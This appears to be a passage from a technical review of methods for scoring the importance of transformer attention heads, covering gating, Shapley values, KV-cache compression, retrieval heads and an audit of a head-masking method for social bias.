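JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, tested Michel and colleagues' score on 40 datasets. Their transformer classifies rows of tables and has 48 heads in six layers. After training, they removed 10, 20, 30 and then 40 heads in order of importance, in reverse order or at random. They did this for a normally trained model and one whose training used the scores to adjust the heads' gates.

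Removing the least important heads first gave the best accuracy in 116 of the 160 comparisons. Random removal won 33, and removing the most important heads first won 11. If the three orders were equally good, each would win about 53. On average, removing the most important heads first was significantly worse than random removal, so the score is informative at both ends of the ranking.

Random removal still won about a fifth of the comparisons, which suggests that the ranking is often imperfect on individual datasets. The experiment also tested only the order of the heads and didn't compare each head's estimated effect with its actual effect. The model is small and doesn't process running text, so the result is only indirect evidence about large language models.

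### Heads that can replace one another

A gradient misses redundant heads, just as single removals do. Suppose a model performs perfectly as long as one of two heads is on:

performance = 1 − (1 − ξ_1)(1 − ξ_2)

When both gates are at 1, the slope of performance with respect to either gate is zero. This correctly predicts that removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both heads takes performance from 1 to 0.

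Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit all the gates together. They keep the model's own weights fixed and give each head a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output. They first train the gates only to predict the right text. From that starting point they train them twice more, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. Call the resulting gates G⁺ and G⁻. A head then gets three scores:

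facilitation = G⁻

interference = 1 − G⁺

irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

A head probably helps with the task if its gate stays open despite pressure to close, and probably does harm if its gate stays closed despite pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure, the head makes little difference to the task. In the example with two redundant heads, pressure towards 0 would normally close one gate and leave the other open, and which one closes would depend on small random differences in training.

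Nam and colleagues found signs of such interchangeable heads when they repeated the procedure ten times on four Llama 3 models. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below.

| Task | Heads that facilitate in every run | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

These figures count heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, any one of which is sufficient for a task. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but noise in the fitting could also contribute. Either way, a head's score from a single run is a poor predictor of whether the model depends on that head.

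One test of the scores started from the G⁺ gates and switched heads off in order. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right answer, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it. This confirms the scores under the gates that produced them, but doesn't show what each head would do in the unmodified model.

Activation patching provides a more independent check. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads that patching had identified as important for simple word tasks and abstract patterns had significantly higher facilitation scores than the other heads. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, which makes agreement easier to find, but they scored the other heads the same way.

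They also trained gates to remove the ability to infer a task from examples while keeping the ability to follow a written instruction for the same task, or the reverse. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. With gates trained to remove instruction-following, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions and only to 92% with examples. With gates trained to remove inference from examples, it fell to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions. Gates fitted to several tasks can therefore predict how removing a whole set of heads affects a new task, though not reliably.

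### Scoring heads as players in a game

In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's success among its members. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Cooperation-Aware Key and Value Management for LLM Inference*, apply it to attention heads in a method called CoKV. If U(S) is the model's performance with the set of heads S, then

Shapley value of head i = average of [U(S with i) − U(S)]

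The average weights every order of adding the heads one by one equally, and S is the set of heads already present when head i is added. In the example with two redundant heads, each head contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so both correctly get equal credit of 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect.

A model with 1,024 heads has about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets, so the exact calculation is impossible. Sun and colleagues instead compare a set with all the heads outside it:

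U(S) − U(all heads not in S)

Averaging these differences in the right way also gives the Shapley value, and each difference improves the estimate for every head in S. The researchers found that a head's average difference at one set size correlates strongly with its average at other sizes, so they sample only a few sizes. They compute the scores once on a validation set, then use them to decide how much cache each head gets.

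With CoKV retaining an average of 1,024 key-value pairs, Qwen3-32B achieved 98.83% of its full-cache performance on LongBench. CoKV also did better than methods that score heads separately. The 98.83% depends partly on which tokens each head keeps, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the Shapley values.

The Shapley value gives the same total weight to every set size, so most of the average comes from models that are missing a large share of their heads. Such models can behave very differently from the original, as OPT-1.3B did when half its heads were removed, so the Shapley value is a questionable guide to the effect of removing one head from an intact model. It is better suited to cache compression, which is CoKV's purpose and restricts many heads at once.

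### Using a proxy to choose a head for testing

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used a proxy to pick a head and then measured its effect by intervention. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. When they changed the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 just before the answer, the model chose 15 instead. The first digit was 1 in both cases, and they had stopped changing the neuron by the time the model chose the second digit, so the effect must have reached that choice through the cached keys and values.

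The researchers used a gradient to help find the neuron. It ranked first among neurons by gradient but only 31st by a score based on its direct effect on the first digit. This wasn't a blind test of the gradient, because the researchers had already seen signs of the neuron's influence in earlier experiments.

The researchers used a proxy based on projections to find which heads carried the effect forward, and it picked out head 26, one of 32 in layer 33. Because the proxy ignored sign, it could suggest that the head mattered but not whether it favoured 17 or 15. The researchers then changed the head's output to what it would have been if two layers' cached values had come from the run without the neuron change. They measured the log-probability of 7 as the second digit minus that of 5. Changing the neuron had lowered this margin from 0.390 to -0.030.

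| Outputs replaced in layer 33 | Length of the change in what the layer writes | Immediate effect on the margin | Final effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 26 | 1.739 | +0.022 | +0.153 |
| The other 31 heads together | 1.733 | +0.023 | +0.034 |

Head 26 accounted for about 82% of the effect of replacing all the outputs in the layer, so it was a good nomination. However, the researchers individually tested only one other head, head 0, whose output changed only slightly, so the result doesn't show that the proxy ranked all 32 heads correctly.

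The table also shows that size and direct effect can both be poor predictors of the final effect. The two replacements were almost equal on both measures, but the one for head 26 had 4.5 times the final effect of the other. The difference came mainly from later MLP layers. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two MLP layers fixed, the gap between the final effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025.

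Both replacements changed the answer back to 17 because the margin was so close to zero that even the smaller effect was enough. With a differently worded prompt, replacing head 26's output moved the margin by 0.101, but the margin was already above 10, so the answer stayed at 17. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the two replacements were equally important in the first prompt and that head 26 was irrelevant in the second.

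## Does a head's score hold for other texts, prompts and moments?

A head's score is computed on particular texts, prompts and positions, so using it elsewhere assumes that the head behaves in much the same way there. The head's weight matrices stay fixed, but its queries, keys and values change with every token. Changing only the query shrinks the toy head's output by a factor of 20.

### From the prompt to the answer

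A head's activity can change within a single answer. This matters for KV cache compression, which usually sets how much cache each head keeps once the model has read the prompt, before anyone can see what the head will attend to while the model writes.

Go and Park designed their method, PeekKV, for this decision. At any one step they score a head by its largest attention weight on a single position in the prompt, excluding the sink and the most recent tokens:

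s = largest a_i among the remaining prompt positions

Adding up each head's scores over the whole generation gives a reference ranking of the heads. Scores from the last prompt token have an average rank correlation of 0.58 with this reference, and scores from the first generated token, one step later, reach 0.77.

Code is an exception. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the correlation at the first generated token is only 0.41. Answers there begin with about five "format tokens" on average, such as the mark that opens a code block or the keyword "def". The heads active at these tokens have little to do with the heads active later. At the first token with real content, such as a function's name, the correlation recovers to 0.77. (Some of this agreement is automatic, because the reference ranking includes the step that predicts it.)

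When the signals are measured also affects accuracy. Keeping a tenth of the cache, PeekKV scored 89.9 on RULER with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 93.9 for the full cache. Using prompt signals to choose which tokens to keep lowered the score only to 89.3, but also using them to divide the cache among heads lowered it to 78.7. On HumanEval, with 40% of the cache, the same two changes lowered the score from 72.0 to 66.5 and then to 62.2.

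These results concern attention, not head output, so a head can rank high in the reference even if its output is close to zero. A head that spreads its weight over many similar value vectors ranks low, although their sum may be long. Go and Park choose tokens by how much removing each one would change the head's output, measured as the length of the change after the output matrix. Scoring heads with the same quantity instead of the largest attention weight didn't improve accuracy on RULER. That experiment tests how well the scores divide up a cache, so it doesn't show that the attention score ranks heads by the size of their output.

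Prompt format can distort the score too. In Mistral-7B, the token just before the first line break acts as a second attention sink and receives 5.5% to 8.9% of the attention in 12 of RULER's 13 tasks. In Llama, no token in the same stretch gets more than 0.6%. Because the score is a maximum, this token could decide the ranking of Mistral's heads. Go and Park therefore exclude everything up to the first line break.

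### Do different heads retrieve each token?

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks heads from token to token while models copy a hidden sentence out of a long text. A head counts as active when the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and matches the token the model produces. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at an average step, and 238 were active at some point.

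The Jaccard index between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads averaged 0.35. This index is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The paper concludes that a fixed list misses most of what happens at a given step.

The index makes the overlap look smaller than it is. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, it can't exceed 13/20, or 0.65. If x heads are in both sets, then

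x / (13 + 20 − x) = 0.35

which gives an x of about 8.6, so roughly two-thirds of the active heads are on the list. When Lin and colleagues lengthened the list to 100 heads, the index fell to 0.12, and they take this as evidence that the active heads don't simply rotate within a larger fixed pool. But the highest possible value is then 13/100, or 0.13, so an index of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads are on the longer list. Their own figures suggest that the heads do rotate within a pool, one that contains about a tenth of the model's heads.

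Which heads in the pool are active still matters. Disabling the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than disabling the same number, on average, from the top of the fixed list. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the researchers identified them by first running each step normally and seeing which token the model produced.

Go and Park found that the ranking of heads is more stable. In their measurements, it holds fairly steady across content tokens, and most of the change happens at format tokens and between the prompt and the answer. The two findings are compatible because a correlation over all heads can stay high even when the few most active heads change rank.

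### Heads with more than one job

A score from one task may cover only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for viewing a head's behaviour on a broad sample of text. The paper's case studies use heads from Claude Haiku 3.5.

Earlier work had found a head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the pieces of a split year, for example from "776" back to "1" in "1776", and does the same with long words such as "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct. A score based on line-breaking prompts would cover only one of them, and removing the head to change line breaking might also affect how the model handles years and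 long words.

Another head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to fetch whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example in a dialogue or when classifying sentiment. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples.

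Scores for a named behaviour can be too strict. The usual induction score counts attention to the token that followed an exact earlier copy of the current one. One head in Haiku 3.5 matches by sound instead. At "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream", which the induction score doesn't count.

Artificial prompts can also make a head's behavior look simpler than it is. Another head attends from a country to a place that isn't in it. Researchers tested it on 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in the same country, when one was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text, and the researchers believe they have explained only part of what the head does with places.

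These heads were chosen because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common such heads are. The evidence comes mainly from attention patterns and the features a head reads and writes, without ablations to measure how much each behaviour affects the model's answers.

### Heads that keep their role

Some heads are more consistent across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that only give examples of it. Some heads were active for both kinds of prompt and produced the same outputs. The comparison used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether these heads behave differently when the model fails.

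*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that recognise which task the examples in a prompt represent from heads that learn the task from those examples. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but the learning heads varied substantially. In Llama models, removing the top 3% of recognition heads found on one dataset brought accuracy close to zero on three others. Accuracy fell less on two further datasets, and less in Qwen models.

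Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured consistency on six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they scored heads and whole MLP layers with a version of integrated gradients and selected the top 10% of these components. In the median case, 88.6% of a prompt's selected components were each selected for at least half of the task's prompts. This is weaker evidence about heads than it seems, because MLP layers are heavily overrepresented. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up more than 93% of the components selected for a task.

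The components were not specific to their tasks either. Removing the components selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for other tasks did. The scoring method made a larger difference. A second method's scores for the same prompts had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the first method's.

A head can also receive different signals from one prompt to another, even when the task is the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. When the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the signals that heads received in GPT-2 depended on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they changed with small differences in wording. When the researchers translated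 the prompts, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether a head's output carries its role into a new prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads badly damaged sums with clock times. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, as would be expected if that head told the model what to calculate. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the output from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338, so the output carried general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model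 and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them.

### DiffHeads: a score for social bias

DiffHeads, a method from 2025 for finding heads that cause social bias, relies on comparing answers to different prompts. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, ask models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Each question comes with two prompts, one requesting a direct answer and one telling the model to think step by step. A second language model labels an answer unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. For each set of answers, a head's score is

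S_h = average over answer positions r of [max(0, (W_O^h z_r) · v_ref)]²

where v_ref is a reference direction taken from the first few tokens of the answer. The score is high when the head writes strongly in that direction, and writes in the opposite direction count as zero. Han and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer, select heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and set their outputs to zero.

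| Direct answers | Unfair answers, no masking | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

Masking lowered Llama's accuracy from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematics problems and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge. The method also lowered unfairness from 13.56 to 5.45 on BBQ, a bias test on which refusing to answer doesn't help. The researchers conclude that a small group of bias heads is active when the model answers directly and mostly inactive when it reasons step by step.

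### Value vector or head output?

Han and colleagues call z_r the head's "value vector", although they introduce the score as a measure of the head's output. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, a later audit of DiffHeads, treats z_r as the head output. Han and colleagues almost certainly meant this too, because the block W_O^h multiplies the head output in the model. If z_r were literally the current token's value vector, the formula would use the recent-value proxy with a window of one token, and the score would no longer depend on where the head attends.

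With literal value vectors, the 28 query heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B would generally get 28 different scores. They share only 4 sets of values, but each head has its own output block, and differences within a group would come only from those blocks. Suppose two heads share the value vector (1, 2), the first head's block passes only the first number on to the reference direction, and the second head's block passes only the second. Their scores are 1² = 1 and 2² = 4. The auditor's further argument, that there would be only 4 distinct scores per layer, therefore does not hold.

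### Answer length or prompt?

The auditor rebuilt the method for the same two models and computed how much higher each head scored on unfair answers than on fair ones. The auditor also computed a second set of scores by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of -0.950 in Qwen and -0.768 in Llama.

One obvious explanation was that the supposed bias heads might simply be active in short answers, since a model usually answers in a few words when it picks a group but explains why when it declines. Further correlational checks were all consistent with this explanation.

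An experiment then contradicted it. The auditor asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two more prompts, one for a single short sentence and one for a choice followed by a detailed explanation. These produced the short fair answers and long unfair answers that the original data lacked. The ten selected heads stayed the same throughout.

With all four prompts pooled, the heads' score still had a correlation of -0.758 with answer length. Within single prompts, that correlation ranged from -0.679 to +0.224, while the correlation with the unfair label was always positive. For the one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score, and the correlation with the label was +0.690. However, these answers were all short, about 10 tokens on average, which weakens any correlation with length. Comparing the prompts avoids that problem. After adjustment for length and label, scores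 were high for the one-sentence prompt and the step-by-step prompt (about 384 tokens on average) but low for the detailed prompt (about 165), a pattern that a measure of length could not produce.

The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 52% for length and label together. The prompts differed in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

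Ruling out length also doesn't show that the score measures bias. In 59 of the 60 one-sentence answers, the unfair label coincided with the presence of a group's name, partly because the auditor's labelling rule includes a check for such names. A head that merely helps the model write the word "men" could get the same score as a head that causes the biased choice.

### What happened when the auditor removed the heads?

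Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference direction comes from. The auditor tried both the final layer and each head's own layer. In Qwen, the two choices gave sets of ten heads with only two in common. The auditor then masked each set on 80 new questions.

| Model and source of the reference direction | Unfair answers before | Unfair answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% |
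| Qwen, head's own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama, head's own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% (excluded) |

The only reduction came from a set that left 31% of Llama's answers unclassifiable, so the auditor excluded it. A judge that can only choose between "fair" and "unfair" may count such damaged answers as fair.

Masking random heads from the same layers gave widely varying results. Among the nine sets that left Qwen's answers mostly intact, the share of unfair answers ranged from 0.641 to 1.000. Han and colleagues report only one random set for each model, which is therefore a weak baseline. But chance alone doesn't easily explain their results, because they lowered unfairness in one-turn dialogues by 29 percentage points in Llama and 21 in Qwen. Among the audit's random sets that left answers mostly intact, the best lowered it by only about 11 and 12 points.

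To check that the experiment could detect an effect, the auditor also masked heads that scored highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 refusals in Qwen and 13 in Llama into biased choices, and turned no biased choices into refusals. Masking can therefore change the answers, but the check doesn't show that the score finds special heads, because masking several random sets of heads in Qwen removed even more refusals.

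The audit's failure to reproduce the reduction does not refute the original result. The auditor used 60 questions to find the heads. Han and colleagues had a pool of 2,516 but needed only about 100 answers for this step. The audit also ran both of its models with weights compressed to four bits, and it labeled answers with a fixed rule applied to their first 250 characters. Those labels matched a human's on 87% of answers, while the original judge's matched on 97% of direct answers and 91% of step-by-step ones.

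The audit has stronger evidence on how much the scores depend on the prompt. In Qwen, head scores from direct answers and from step-by-step answers had a corrected correlation of only 0.286 to 0.489, though this estimate rests on just nine unfair step-by-step answers. The prompt also affected behaviour more than any set of heads did. The audit's questions included a role-play persona, and on 61 of them, removing it lowered Qwen's share of unfair answers from 0.967 to 0.180.
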